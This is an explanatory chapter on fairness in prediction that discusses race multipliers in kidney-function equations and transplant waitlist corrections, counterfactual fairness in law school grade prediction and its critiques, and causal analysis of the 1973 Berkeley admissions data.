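The kidney equations had a much better label. Doctors judge kidney function by the glomerular filtration rate (GFR), the volume of blood plasma the kidneys filter per minute, adjusted for body size. Researchers can measure GFR by infusing a substance and timing its removal, but this is too slow and expensive for routine care. Most doctors instead estimate it from creatinine, a muscle waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail to remove it.

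kidney function → creatinine ← muscle, diet and other influences

Blood creatinine level is an effect of kidney function, so a rule that predictors may use only causes of the target would rule out the standard blood test.

In 1999 researchers fitted an equation to 1,070 patients whose GFR they had measured. They found that Black patients had a higher GFR than others with the same creatinine, age and sex, and a simplified version of their equation multiplied Black patients' estimates by 1.21. In 2009 a research group called the Chronic Kidney Disease Epidemiology Collaboration published a replacement with a multiplier of 1.159. For a man with creatinine above 0.9 milligrams per decilitre, the 2009 equation is:

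GFR = 141 × (creatinine/0.9)^−1.209 × 0.9929^age × 1.159 if Black

For a 60-year-old man with a creatinine of 3.5, the estimated GFR is 141 × 0.194 × 0.652, or 17.8, without the multiplier for Black patients and 20.6 with it. American patients who are not yet on dialysis can start to build up waiting time for a transplant when their GFR falls to 20. A white man with this blood test result would already qualify, while a Black man would have to wait until his kidneys got worse.

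Williams (2023), in *Retaining Race in Chronic Kidney Disease Diagnosis and Treatment*, argues that the comparison misleads because the two men have the same creatinine but probably not the same kidney function. If Black patients have a higher GFR at a given creatinine, the multiplier lets doctors treat patients with equal kidney function alike. It does not imply that Black people have better kidneys.

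As with the red car, adding race may correct the average for each group without making every individual's estimate accurate. The multiplier raises the estimate by the same factor for a thin Black man with little muscle as for a Black weightlifter.

### The muscle explanation

The 1999 paper supported its use of race with a remark that Black people have more muscle on average. In *Use of Race in Kidney Function Estimation*, Mohottige, Olabisi and Boulware (2023) find that the studies cited for this remark were weak because they used convenience samples and unvalidated measures of muscle. Also, staff in the kidney study assigned participants' race by skin colour.

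Williams replies that the researchers derived the multiplier from measured kidney function, so it does not depend on the muscle explanation. This is correct statistically, but a multiplier that nobody can explain might not work for patients unlike those in the original studies, and this one often didn't. According to Mohottige and colleagues, equations with the multiplier greatly overestimated kidney function in several groups of Black patients in Africa and Europe.

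Williams suggests that people in those places have less muscle than Black Americans. Body weight excluding fat averages 58.6 kg among Black Americans, but 47.5 kg in Ghana and 46.8 kg among Black South Africans. This explanation may well be right, but it suggests that race is a poor substitute for measuring muscle. It also weakens Williams's other argument, that creatinine rises with African ancestry, since ancestry alone would not explain why the multiplier works worse in Africa.

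Direct tests of the muscle explanation have given mixed results. In a French study that Williams describes, differences in muscle, measured on CT scans, accounted for almost all of the racial difference in creatinine. *Estimated glomerular filtration rate equations in people of self-reported black ethnicity* reports that accounting for body composition reduced the correction from 20% to 3.3% in one American cohort. But Hsu, Yang and colleagues (2021), who studied 1,248 American patients, found that dropping race made creatinine estimates less accurate even after they adjusted for other influences on creatinine. Williams attributes this result to their imprecise method of measuring muscle. Muscle probably explains a large part of the difference, but the cause of the rest is uncertain.

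### The equation without race

In 2021 a task force of the two main American kidney organisations recommended a new equation that the Collaboration had fitted without race. The Collaboration had tested several equations on 4,050 people with measured GFR, including 579 Black people. The table gives the median error for each group. A positive number means the equation overestimated kidney function.

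| Equation | Black patients | Other patients |
|---|---|---|
| Creatinine, with the 2009 multiplier | +3.7 | +0.5 |
| Creatinine, with the multiplier deleted | −7.1 | +0.5 |
| Creatinine, fitted again without race (2021) | −3.6 | +3.9 |
| Cystatin C alone | +0.1 | −0.7 |
| Creatinine and cystatin C, fitted again without race (2021) | −0.1 | +2.9 |

The old equation overestimated Black patients' kidney function in this test, as its critics said. Some hospitals had already deleted just the multiplier, which led to a larger underestimate. The new creatinine equation underestimates kidney function for Black patients and overestimates it for everyone else, and the gap between the groups' errors is more than twice as large as under the old equation.

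Suppose that, at a given creatinine, GFR averages 68 in Black patients and 60 in others. An equation without race can give only one estimate for both groups. If a quarter of the patients used to fit it are Black, that estimate will be about 62, which is on average six too low for Black patients and two too high for the rest. If half are Black, it will be 64, and both errors will be four. When the Collaboration varied the share of Black participants in its data, the errors moved between the groups in this way, but the gap between them stayed the same. The accuracy of a patient's estimate therefore depends partly on who took part in the original studies.

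These errors are small compared with the uncertainty in any one estimate. For every equation in the table, 84% to 93% of estimates came within 30% of measured GFR in both groups. The test provides little evidence about patients who need a transplant, because only 14 of the Black participants had a GFR below 30.

Cystatin C is a protein that healthy kidneys also filter from the blood. Muscle and diet affect it less than they affect creatinine. An equation that uses cystatin C alone, without race, almost eliminates the gap between the groups. *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US* reports that Hsu and colleagues also found that race made no difference to the accuracy of cystatin C equations. Combining the two markers gives more reliable estimates for individuals, with about 90% falling within 30% of measured GFR in both groups. Doctors can therefore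 avoid most of the problem without settling why creatinine differs by race. The obstacle is that fewer laboratories offered a quick and cheap test for cystatin C than for creatinine.

### Correcting the transplant list

In July 2022, the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which runs the American transplant system, banned equations that use race. From January 2023 it also required hospitals to look for Black patients on their waiting lists who would have qualified earlier without the multiplier, and to move their starting dates back. Under the 2021 equation, the 60-year-old man with a creatinine of 3.5 has an estimated GFR of 19.2. If he had an old record of that test, he could claim waiting time from its date.

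Many patients have no record of the earlier blood tests needed for a correction. Obayemi, Fonteh and colleagues (2026), in *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation*, reviewed 274 Black patients whom the network had identified as candidates for a correction at the largest transplant centre in Illinois. Only 109 received one, gaining a median of 1.7 years of credited waiting time. Another 104 lacked the necessary results, often because other clinics had done the tests. Nine had died before the hospital assessed them. In 2025 the network's minority affairs committee proposed stricter rules on how hospitals notify patients and search for old results (OPTN, 2025).

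HealthDay's *Wait-Time Modification Policy Tied to Increase in Kidney Transplants in Black Individuals* reports that 21,119 patients nationwide had been credited with extra waiting time by June 2025. It also describes a study by Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues, who examined records of 181,314 transplant candidates before and after the policy began. The study linked the policy to a short-term increase of 5.3 transplants per 1,000 listings of Black candidates, according to epocrates' *Race-neutral kidney function policy boosts transplant access for Black patients* (2026). The study was not a randomised trial, so other changes in the transplant system could account for part of the increase.

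The correction assumes that Black patients should have qualified at the same creatinine level as white patients. If their kidneys were working somewhat better at that level, some of them have received credit for time when their true GFR was still above 20. The old equation's error of 3.7 points suggests that at least some of the delay was real, but the Collaboration's test included too few Black participants near the threshold to show how much.

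### Patients' welfare

The same argument is going on in other fields of medicine. KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026) reports that a growing number of specialties and institutions have moved away from tools that use race.

The main case against this movement is that it can harm patients. *Patient-Centered Appraisal of Race-Free Clinical Risk Assessment* takes the point of view of a doctor who wants the best outcome for each patient. Suppose that a treatment is worth its side effects for anyone whose risk of a disease is above 6%. Among patients with a certain symptom, the risk is 12% in one racial group and 4% in another. A doctor who knows this will treat only the first group. Ignoring race would harm one of the groups and benefit neither. If the groups are equally large, every patient appears to have a risk of 8%, so the second group gets a treatment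 that does it more harm than good. If the first group makes up only an eighth of the patients, everyone appears to have a risk of 5%, so the first group misses a treatment that would help it.

The kidney equation has similar effects. A 60-year-old white man with a creatinine of 1.3 has an estimated GFR of 58.9 under the 2009 equation and 62.9 under the new one. A GFR below 60 for three months counts as chronic kidney disease, so he may lose a diagnosis and the treatment that goes with it, although his kidneys have not changed. Williams cites a projection that 5.5 million people who are not Black would lose the diagnosis and 434,000 Black people would gain it. The Collaboration's estimates, based on a national health survey, implied a fall of about 3.2 million in the first group and a rise of about 620,000 in the second.

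A diagnosis does not always benefit the patient. Doctors avoid some drugs when a patient's GFR is low, so an estimate that is too low can deprive a Black patient of a useful drug, and an estimate that is too high can expose a white patient to a dangerous one. This supports the welfare argument, since patients generally do best when the estimate is accurate.

The argument is less persuasive for transplants. Better information about one patient's risk of disease takes nothing away from other patients, but there are too few kidneys for everyone on the waiting list, so moving one patient up moves another down. Accuracy still matters for deciding who qualifies, but choosing between two imperfect equations also affects who waits longer.

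The welfare argument also depends on having the right label. Adding race to the hospital's cost model would have made its predictions more accurate but its selection of patients worse. The argument assumes that doctors use race only to improve their estimates, but many critics of the kidney multiplier believe that it also encouraged doctors to see Black patients' bodies as inherently different.

Mohottige and colleagues argue that race is an inappropriate surrogate for creatinine or muscle mass. On this view, a doctor who thinks muscle distorts the test should measure muscle or use a marker that muscle affects less. For kidney function, the evidence on cystatin C, which is such a marker, largely supports them. Cystatin C gives doctors much of the accuracy that Williams wants without asking anyone's race, and it should also help the thin Black man whose kidney function the multiplier misestimated.

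But a patient whose clinic can measure only creatinine still needs an estimate. Williams would give Black patients and others separate equations, which would keep the average error small in both groups. The task force preferred one equation for everyone and urged wider use of cystatin C. Its choice is easier to defend if laboratories adopt the cystatin C test quickly. Until they do, some patients of every race will get less accurate estimates than an equation that includes race could have given them.

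## Law school grades and counterfactual fairness

Developers who worry about race usually either include it in a model or leave it out. In 2017 Kusner and colleagues proposed a third approach, which they called counterfactual fairness, in which developers estimate how race has shaped a person's record and predict only from what remains. It is the best-known attempt to express the causal view of fairness in mathematics, but it requires more than using causal features. Under this standard, a lender can't use income as it stands if race has influenced it, even though income influences whether a borrower repays.

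Kusner and colleagues' main example was predicting law school grades. The Law School Admission Council surveyed 163 American law schools and recorded each student's race, sex, grade-point average (GPA) from before law school, score on the Law School Admission Test (LSAT) and average first-year grade. The data cover 21,790 students, about 16% of whom were not white, according to *Counterfactual Situation Testing* (2025). A school might want to predict the first-year grade from the other data. Kusner and colleagues believed that social conditions had biased the GPA, the LSAT score and the first-year grade.

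### What the definition requires

Let A be a protected attribute such as race, and let X be the other recorded features. Let U stand for a person's background factors, which influence the record but which nothing in the record influences. Write Ŷ(a) for the prediction that a person would get with race a. A predictor is counterfactually fair if:

P(Ŷ(a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(a′) = y | X = x, A = a)

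This must hold for every prediction y, every record x and every pair of races a and a′. Both sides describe the same people, whose actual race is a and actual record is x. The left side is the actual probability of prediction y, and the right side is the probability if their race had been a′. Changing their race leaves their background factors the same but may change their features. If race influences LSAT scores, a student would have had a different score with a different race. An auditor who changes only the race on an application is therefore not testing for counterfactual fairness.

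Counterfactual fairness is stricter than the condition discussed for criminal risk scores, which is that race should have no overall influence on who gets flagged. That condition compares averages, and Kusner and colleagues point out that a predictor could meet it while treating half of a group much worse because of their race and the other half much better.

The simplest way to satisfy the definition is to use only variables that race does not influence. In a causal graph, these are the variables that no chain of arrows from race reaches. Changing someone's race in the model doesn't change these variables, so it doesn't change any prediction calculated from them. A predictor can also use features that race influences if the influences cancel out, as they do when an insurer's linear model includes both race and car colour.

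Designers rarely know all of a person's background factors. Kusner and colleagues therefore offer three levels of assumption.

| Level | What the designer assumes | What the predictor uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Which recorded features race influences | Recorded features that race does not influence |
| 2 | Hidden factors that affect the recorded features, with some randomness | An estimate of the hidden factors |
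| 3 | An exact equation for each feature, with an error term | The error terms |

Level 1 needs the least knowledge but often leaves nothing to predict from. Level 3 keeps the most information about each person but depends on the strongest assumptions.

### Changing race in the model

To find out what a person's record would have been with a different race, an analyst first infers the person's background factors from the actual record. The analyst then changes race in the model's equations and recalculates every feature that race influences.

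Suppose that score = 30 + 5A + U, where A is 1 for members of an advantaged group and 0 for everyone else, and U has the same distribution in both groups. A candidate with A = 0 and a score of 33 has U = 3. With A = 1 and the same U, she would have scored 38. A predictor that uses the score would rate her more highly if she were in the advantaged group, but a predictor that uses U instead would rate her the same in either group. It would also distinguish her from an advantaged candidate who scored 33, because his U is −2 and he would have scored only 28 in her group.

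These answers depend on an equation that nobody can fully test. Suppose that U is distributed symmetrically around zero and that the true equation for the advantaged group is 35 − U instead of 35 + U. Each group's scores would have the same distribution as before, but the candidate who scored 33 would have scored 32 in the advantaged group, not 38. Even if an experiment could assign people to groups at random, it would not reveal which equation was right, because nobody can observe the same person in both groups.

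Such a complete reversal is unlikely, but poor schooling quite plausibly holds some students back much more than others, and this would also change the counterfactual scores. Kusner and colleagues accept that such equations are generally unfalsifiable and call them "conjectures". This problem is separate from doubts about what it would mean to change someone's race at all.

### Predicting first-year grades

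Kusner and colleagues could not build a Level 1 predictor from the law school data because they thought race and sex influenced every academic measure in it. Kim (2025), in *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Machine Learning Models on Educational Datasets*, also used Level 2 for these data but used Level 1 elsewhere.

For Level 2, Kusner and colleagues assumed that each student had a hidden level of knowledge, unrelated to race or sex:

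race and sex → GPA, LSAT score and first-year grade ← knowledge

They estimated each student's knowledge from the data and used that estimate to predict the student's first-year grade. For Level 3, they predicted each student's GPA and LSAT score from race and sex alone, subtracted these predictions from the actual figures, and used the remainders to predict first-year grades. For example, a student whose LSAT score was three points above the prediction for her race and sex had an LSAT remainder of three.

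They trained the models on 80% of the students and tested them on the rest. The table gives each model's root mean squared error, which measures the typical size of its mistakes, with extra weight on large ones.

| Predictor | Information used | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Full | GPA, LSAT, race and sex | 0.873 |
| Race-blind | GPA and LSAT | 0.894 |
| Level 3 | Remainders of GPA and LSAT | 0.918 |
| Level 2 | Estimated knowledge | 0.929 |

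The fair predictors' errors were 5% and 6% larger than the full model's. But this comparison uses students' actual first-year grades, which Kusner and colleagues consider biased, so a predictor that removed only the bias would still look less accurate. They make a similar point about the COMPAS dispute, where calibration and equal error rates both compare predictions with an outcome that race may have influenced. They would rather predict the part that race has not influenced.

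"Counterfactual Fairness" tested the full and race-blind predictors by using the Level 2 model to simulate students with their actual race and sex and with different ones. Both predictors gave different results when race changed, although the race-blind one came closer to passing. Changing sex made little difference, because sex had only a weak influence on GPA and LSAT scores in the fitted model.

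This test assumes that the Level 2 model is true. Kusner and colleagues reply that researchers usually test causal methods on simulated data that fit the methods' assumptions, to see how well they work with limited data. That is a reasonable aim, but the experiment provides no evidence that the model describes real law students.

### The comparison with demographic parity

Demographic parity requires predictions to have the same distribution in every group:

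P(Ŷ = y | A = a) = P(Ŷ = y | A = a′)

Critics of demographic parity object that it ignores how a decision-maker treats individuals. A college could satisfy the criterion by admitting the best tenth of one group and a random tenth of another. Counterfactual fairness seemed to avoid this problem because it compares each person with a counterfactual version of themselves.

Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argue that counterfactual fairness and demographic parity differ little. If a prediction depends only on background factors, and these have the same distribution in every group, then so does the prediction. Counterfactual fairness therefore implies demographic parity. Conversely, they take any predictor that satisfies demographic parity and treat its output as the background factor. The output is unrelated to race, so the predictor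 is counterfactually fair in the resulting causal model.

They also repeated the law school experiment and added two simple methods. One measures how far a student is above or below the average for students of the same race and sex, then converts that distance to the scale for all students. The other uses ranks, so a student at the 80th percentile of her own group gets the grade at the 80th percentile of the whole student body. They then used a statistical test to compare the predictions for four groups defined by race and sex.

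| Predictor | Error | Did the test find differences between groups? |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.881 | Yes |
| Level 3 | 0.908 | Yes |
| Distance from the group average | 0.919 | No |
| Rank within the group | 0.921 | No |
| Race-blind | 0.933 | Yes |
| Level 2 | 0.936 | No |

Both simple methods had smaller errors than Level 2, the only causal method to pass the test. Level 3 removes the average effects of race and sex, but other differences between groups can remain. The simple methods also ranked students within each group in the same order as the full model, while the causal methods often changed the order. Rosenblatt and Witter think people will trust a fair algorithm more if it preserves this order.

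Silva (2024), who co-wrote the original paper, responds in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*. He agrees that counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity in simple causal graphs, but denies that it does so in every graph. For example, a feature may correlate with race because both depend on ancestry. If race doesn't influence the feature, a counterfactually fair predictor may use it, and its predictions can then differ between racial groups. Kusner and colleagues suggest that designers should usually protect the common cause as well in such cases. Silva regards that choice as a value judgement that the definition leaves open.

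Silva rejects the argument in the other direction, because calling a predictor's output a real background factor does not make it one. Under the reversed equation for test scores, a predictor that subtracts 30 + 5A from each score has the same distribution of outputs in both groups, so it satisfies demographic parity. But the candidate with an output of 3 would have had −3 in the other group, so the predictor is not counterfactually fair. Silva's own example is similar, with normally distributed scores and an unknown correlation between the scores each person would get in the two groups.

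Silva is right that demographic parity does not guarantee counterfactual fairness. But a law school with only its students' records can't check the extra assumption he needs, though it can check for demographic parity. Giving a hidden factor a name doesn't make the assumption checkable. Kusner and colleagues also analysed 38,609 police stops of men in New York, using a hidden factor that they labelled "Criminality", and admitted that their model had no solid theoretical basis.

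Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues (2026) prove in *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* that, under their assumptions, counterfactual fairness means demographic parity among people of equal ability. Suppose that half the students in each of two groups are strong. A college admits 60% of strong students and 20% of weak ones in the first group, and 20% of strong students and 60% of weak ones in the second. It admits 40% of each group, which satisfies demographic parity, but a strong student in the second group is a third as likely to be admitted as an equally strong student in the first.

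Their version of the definition is less individual than the original. When they change a student's group, they keep ability fixed but redraw other influences at random, such as a noisy neighbour who disrupts homework. Their method adjusts the predictions of any trained model by ranking each student against others of the same ability and group, then averaging the predictions at that rank across groups. The guaranteed limit on the remaining unfairness roughly halves when the amount of data grows eightfold. But the method requires a value for each student's ability, which they assume can be worked out from the student's features and group.

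### People missing from the data

The law school data include only students who enrolled. If schools consider both race and signs of knowledge, admission is a collider. Race and knowledge could then be correlated among enrolled students even if they are unrelated in the general population, and the Level 2 model assumes that they are unrelated.

Silva discusses an example of this problem from a 2022 paper by Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic. Suppose a disability halves the time a student can spend studying. Anyone who has the disability and still gets good enough grades to apply to law school is probably exceptional. But among applicants, those with the disability might do about as well as the rest. A model based only on applicants would then estimate that the disability makes little difference and rate an exceptional applicant as average.

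Silva replies that counterfactual fairness can recognise the exceptional applicant. Suppose two applicants both score 33, only one has the disability, and the disability never raises a score. The applicant with the disability would have scored at least 33 without it, and the other would have scored at most 33 with it. A predictor that gives credit for both actual and counterfactual scores will rank the applicant with the disability at least as high as the other. This answer works if the designer already knows how much the disability lowers scores. A model that has learned from applicants alone that the disability makes no difference would rank the two equally. Silva agrees that this kind of selection is a serious problem for causal modelling.

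### Fewer graduates and less diversity

Fairness criteria usually interfere to some extent with a decision-maker's other aims. In *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022) argue that causal criteria often also harm an aim they seem designed to help. They consider a college that wants its students to graduate and wants to admit more people from an underrepresented group. The college will typically do worse on both aims under a causal criterion than it could without one.

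Suppose the college has 100 places and 100 applicants from each of two groups. Strong applicants have an 80% chance of graduating and weak ones a 40% chance. Because of unequal schooling, 40 applicants from the underrepresented group are strong, compared with 60 from the other group. The college could hold a lottery, or it could set a separate standard for each group, admitting all 40 strong applicants and 12 weak ones from the underrepresented group and 48 strong applicants from the other.

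| | Lottery | Separate standards |
|---|---|---|
| Admitted from the underrepresented group | 50 | 52 |
| Admitted from the other group | 50 | 48 |
| Expected graduates | 60 | 75 |

The second policy is better for anyone who values graduation and diversity, however they weigh the two, so the lottery is Pareto dominated. Nilforoshan and colleagues prove that such a better alternative exists in almost every case in which a college must follow counterfactual fairness or one of several related criteria. They assume that decision-makers agree on how to rank applicants within a group and differ only in how much they value diversity. "Almost every" means that if each possible population of applicants were a point in space, the exceptions would take up no volume.

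The lottery is a realistic comparison because counterfactual fairness can require one. Nilforoshan and colleagues simulated 100,000 applicants to a college that knew only their race and test score. In their model, race affected educational opportunities, which affected both preparation for college and test scores. If an applicant's race had been different, they could have had any score, though some scores were more likely than others.

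Counterfactual fairness then requires that an applicant's chance of admission equal the average chance of all the people he might have been. Suppose the highest chance any applicant has is 90%, and someone in group A has it. The versions of him in group B must average 90%, and none can have more, so they must all have exactly 90%, whatever their scores. Every other applicant in group A could also have been any of those people, so they must all have a 90% chance too. The college therefore can't prefer applicants with higher scores. If it also knew their ages, and age had no causal connection with race, it could choose by age but still not by score.

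This result depends on uncertainty about what each person would have scored in the other group. With the equation score = 30 + 5A + U, a change of group moves every score by exactly five points. The college could then admit everyone in the disadvantaged group who scored at least 33 and everyone in the other group who scored at least 38. Nilforoshan and colleagues expect such uniform effects to be rare. Level 3 models often assume them, and so avoid the lottery by ignoring differences in how race affects people. A Level 2 predictor avoids the lottery only if the college can measure each student's knowledge exactly. In practice the college must estimate knowledge from scores that partly reflect luck, and the estimate might have been different if the student had belonged to another group.

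Silva offers a partial defence by distinguishing predictions from decisions. On his account, counterfactual fairness applies to the prediction of a student's success, and the college can then consider other aims, such as admitting a minimum number of students from some background. The college could thus avoid the lottery. But if it treats applicants differently by race at the second stage, its final decisions, which are what applicants care about, may no longer be counterfactually fair.

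Since the Supreme Court's 2023 ruling on race in admissions, American colleges can't openly set separate standards by race. A predictor that subtracts the estimated effect of race from each score could be challenged on the same grounds.

### When race affects the outcome

A counterfactually fair prediction can be wrong about what will happen. Silva imagines a business owner whose customers are prejudiced. The owner may be as capable as anyone else, but the business is more likely to fail, so a lender that ignored the effects of prejudice could leave the owner in debt. He suggests that a bank use an ordinary prediction to screen out extreme cases and then rank the remaining applicants with the fair one. He also wants public funds, charities or tax incentives for banks to cover some of the losses, so that the borrower does not bear all the risk.

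Beigang would change the criterion instead, by limiting a protected attribute's effect on a prediction to its effect on the target. He calls this causal relevance fairness. For a person with race a and features x, the effect of race on the target is:

α(Y) = P(Y(a) = y | X = x, A = a) − P(Y(a′) = y | X = x, A = a)

The effect on the prediction, α(Ŷ), has the same form, and Beigang requires that α(Ŷ) ≤ α(Y). For example, if a learning disability slightly lowers a student's marks, a school may predict slightly lower marks but not terrible ones. If a protected attribute has no effect on the target, it must have no effect on the prediction either, and the rule is then the same as counterfactual fairness.

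The rule works well for drivers with poor eyesight but protects less well against injustice. If prejudiced employers make Black borrowers more likely to default, the rule allows a lender to lower those borrowers' scores correspondingly. Beigang avoids this result only by assuming that ethnicity has no effect on creditworthiness. If that assumption is false, his rule treats an unjustly unemployed borrower like a driver with poor eyesight. Treating them differently requires asking how the attribute affects the outcome, as well as how much.

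### Agreement with other measures of fairness

In *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, Anthis and Veitch (2023) study cases where race does not affect the true outcome and appears to predict it only because the data are biased. They show that counterfactual fairness is then equivalent to a familiar measure of group fairness, and that the right measure depends on how the bias arose.

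| Source of the bias | Example | Equivalent measure |
|---|---|---|
| Race affects the label but not the target | Police record more of the crimes that one group commits | Demographic parity |
| Race and the outcome both affect who is in the data | Sick people and richer people are more likely to have laboratory tests | Equalized odds (another name for classification parity) |
| Race and other features both affect who is in the data | A bank has records only for people who chose to be its customers | Calibration |

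If these conditions hold, an auditor can test for counterfactual fairness without simulating anyone's life with a different race. The table also helps in thinking about COMPAS. If Black and white defendants commit crimes at the same rate and the difference in arrests is due entirely to policing, demographic parity is the right standard, and calibration to arrests doesn't show that COMPAS is fair. But someone who thinks discrimination also affects crime, for instance through poverty, can't use this result.

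Anthis and Veitch also show that fairness need not reduce accuracy. When the bias comes from who is in the data, the best counterfactually fair predictor can also be the most accurate one for a population without that bias. They tested this by adding artificial bias to census income records. When the outcome affected who was in the data, the ordinary model was right 87.7% of the time on biased data, compared with 86.1% for the fair model. On unbiased data, the fair model was right 86.6% of the time and the ordinary model 85.7%. They found no equally simple guarantee for biased labels, where accuracy depends on how the label came to differ from the truth.

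These results do not cover the law school example. In the graph that Kusner and colleagues used, race affects first-year grades directly, so the association between them is not just a product of biased data. A school that removed the effect of race would be making a moral choice about which grades to predict, and could not justify that choice by claiming more accurate predictions.

### Doing without a causal graph

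More recent work tries to apply counterfactual fairness when nobody knows the causal graph. Robertson, Hollmann and colleagues (2025), in *FairPFN*, trained a neural network on data from about 1.5 million invented causal models. They generated each outcome twice, once with the influence of a protected attribute and once without it. The network learned to predict the second version from data that contained the first. A user gives it a new dataset and identifies the protected attribute, but doesn't have to specify the causal graph. The network performed well in tests on invented and real cases.

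This makes the criterion easier to use, but the network still relies on causal assumptions, because many causal models can fit the same data. It favours simple explanations like those in its training data, in which the protected attribute has two values and no causes of its own. A law school that disagreed with Kusner and colleagues could argue that a particular arrow in their graph should not be there, but assumptions the network learned from millions of invented examples would be much harder to challenge.

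*Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* (2026) deals with the same uncertainty and describes a measure that is easier to interpret than a difference between distributions. An auditor counts how many refusals would become approvals, and how many approvals would become refusals, if the protected attribute were different. A regulator could set a limit on either number, but the auditor would still need a causal model to work out what each person's features would have been.

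## Berkeley admissions and the choice of permitted causal paths

Under counterfactual fairness, a prediction may not depend on a protected attribute through any causal path. Many researchers think some paths should be allowed, and their standard example is graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley. The case concerns sex, but researchers have since extended the methods developed from it to race.

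In the autumn of 1973, 8,442 men and 4,321 women applied to Berkeley's graduate programmes. The university admitted 44% of the men and 35% of the women. As Pearl and Mackenzie (2018) recount in *The Book of Why*, an associate dean named Eugene Hammel looked for the departments responsible and found that most seemed, if anything, to favour women. He took the figures to the statistician Peter Bickel. In *Science* in 1975, Bickel, Hammel and J. W. O'Connell explained the gap by showing that women had tended to apply to departments that were hard for anyone to get into.

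The pattern is clear in the six largest departments, which received over a third of the applications. Freedman, Pisani and Purves (1998), in *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?*, give these figures:

| Department | Men admitted | Women admitted | Men who applied | Women who applied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62% | 82% | 825 | 108 |
| B | 63% | 68% | 560 | 25 |
| C | 37% | 34% | 325 | 593 |
| D | 33% | 35% | 417 | 375 |
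| E | 28% | 24% | 191 | 393 |
| F | 6% | 7% | 373 | 341 |
| All six | 45% | 30% | 2,691 | 1,835 |

Women were admitted at a higher rate than men in four of the six departments. But half the men applied to departments A or B, which admitted most of their applicants, and only 7% of the women did, so men had the higher admission rate overall. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. When Freedman and colleagues gave each department the same weight for both sexes, the average admission rate was 39% for men and 43% for women.

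Bickel and his colleagues concluded that the university had not discriminated against women. Society had steered women towards crowded fields long before they applied.

### Direct and indirect effects

In a causal graph, sex can influence admission by two routes:

sex → department → admission

sex → admission

Department is a mediator on the first route. Bickel argued that only the second route, the direct effect, would count as discrimination by Berkeley. Pearl and Mackenzie find the same idea in a 1996 ruling in which a federal appeals court asked whether an employer would have acted differently if the employee's race or sex had been different and "everything else had been the same".

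Pearl measures the direct effect with an imaginary experiment in which women apply to the departments they prefer but write "male" on the form. If men and women who apply to the same department are otherwise comparable, the admission rates in the table are enough to work out the result.

| | Women's choice of departments | Men's choice of departments |
|---|---|---|
| Women's admission rates | 30.3% | 51.5% |
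| Men's admission rates | 30.3% | 44.5% |

Treating the women who applied as men would not have raised their admission rate, while treating the men as women would have raised theirs by seven percentage points, mainly because so many men applied to department A. The size of the direct effect therefore depends on which group the analyst starts with. *Causal Fairness Analysis* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2022) proposes averaging the two results. For Berkeley, this gives women a direct advantage of 3.5 points and an indirect disadvantage of 17.7 points through their choice of department, which together make up the 14.2-point gap in admission rates.

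Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues (2025) point out in *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* that a direct effect of zero can hide departments that discriminate in opposite directions. In the first column, women's lower admission rates in C and E almost exactly cancel their higher rates elsewhere, so the average is about zero. Hammel had wanted to find individual departments that discriminated, and the original table is more useful for that than the average.

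### Kruskal's objection

After the article appeared, the statistician William Kruskal wrote to Bickel that it did not clear Berkeley. An unrecorded factor, such as an applicant's state of residence, might influence both where people applied and whether they got in:

sex → department ← state of residence → admission

Department is now a collider, so men and women in the same department may differ in where they come from, even if men and women in general do not. Kruskal invented two departments that admitted only in-state men and out-of-state women. He chose the numbers so that Bickel's method would detect no sex bias.

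A simpler version has 300 men and 300 women, with 180 of each living in the state.

| | Men in state | Men out of state | Men admitted | Women in state | Women out of state | Women admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Department 1 | 160 | 40 | 160 of 200 (80%) | 20 | 80 | 80 of 100 (80%) |
| Department 2 | 20 | 80 | 20 of 100 (20%) | 160 | 40 | 40 of 200 (20%) |

Each of the two departments admits men and women at the same rate, yet every applicant would have received the opposite decision if their sex had been different. Overall, 60% of men and 40% of women get in. Applicants' choice of department explains none of this gap, because both departments apply the same rule, but an analyst who compared men and women within departments would attribute the whole gap to that choice.

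The method can also find discrimination where there is none. Suppose an engineering department admits 80% of well-prepared applicants and 20% of the rest, regardless of sex. If other people have discouraged all but the most confident women from applying, perhaps 90% of the women who apply are well prepared, compared with half of the men. The department will then admit 74% of the women and 50% of the men, and will look biased against men. Something similar may explain why department A admitted 82% of women and 62% of men. If such a department admitted both sexes at the same rate, it would probably be discriminating against women.

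Bickel replied that a department, which makes decisions, is different from a state of residence, which is a criterion for making them. That is a good reason to look at departments separately, but it doesn't make the applicants within them comparable. Pearl and Mackenzie regard the problem as solved because a causal graph shows that the analyst must adjust for residence as well as department. The analyst can do so only if someone has recorded residence, or whatever the hidden factor is. Kruskal doubted that records alone could settle the matter and suggested that an experiment with fake applications might.

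Bhadane and colleagues examined what one can conclude from the admissions records if a hidden factor might influence both choice of department and admission. For each department, their test calculates the share of all male applicants to Berkeley who applied to that department and were admitted, calculates the same share for women, and keeps the larger. It does the same for rejections and adds the two numbers. If the total for any department is above one, the hidden factor alone cannot explain the data, so sex must have influenced admission directly.

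The highest total at Berkeley is 0.32, for department C, so they call the question of fairness "undecidable" from these data. But the test could hardly have given another answer. Department C attracted 12% of the men and 32% of the women. If it had admitted all of those men and none of those women, its total would still have been only 0.44. The test allows that the men and women who chose C may have been completely different kinds of applicant. The fact that the data passed is therefore no evidence in Berkeley's favour.

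### Resolving variables and proxies

Even with perfect records, someone would have to decide whether the causal path through department was acceptable. Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues made that decision an explicit part of their method in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (2017). They call a variable "resolving" if a protected attribute influences it in a way we accept as non-discriminatory. A prediction shows unresolved discrimination if any causal path leads from the attribute to the prediction without passing through a resolving variable. If department is resolving, only the direct path from sex to admission is a problem.

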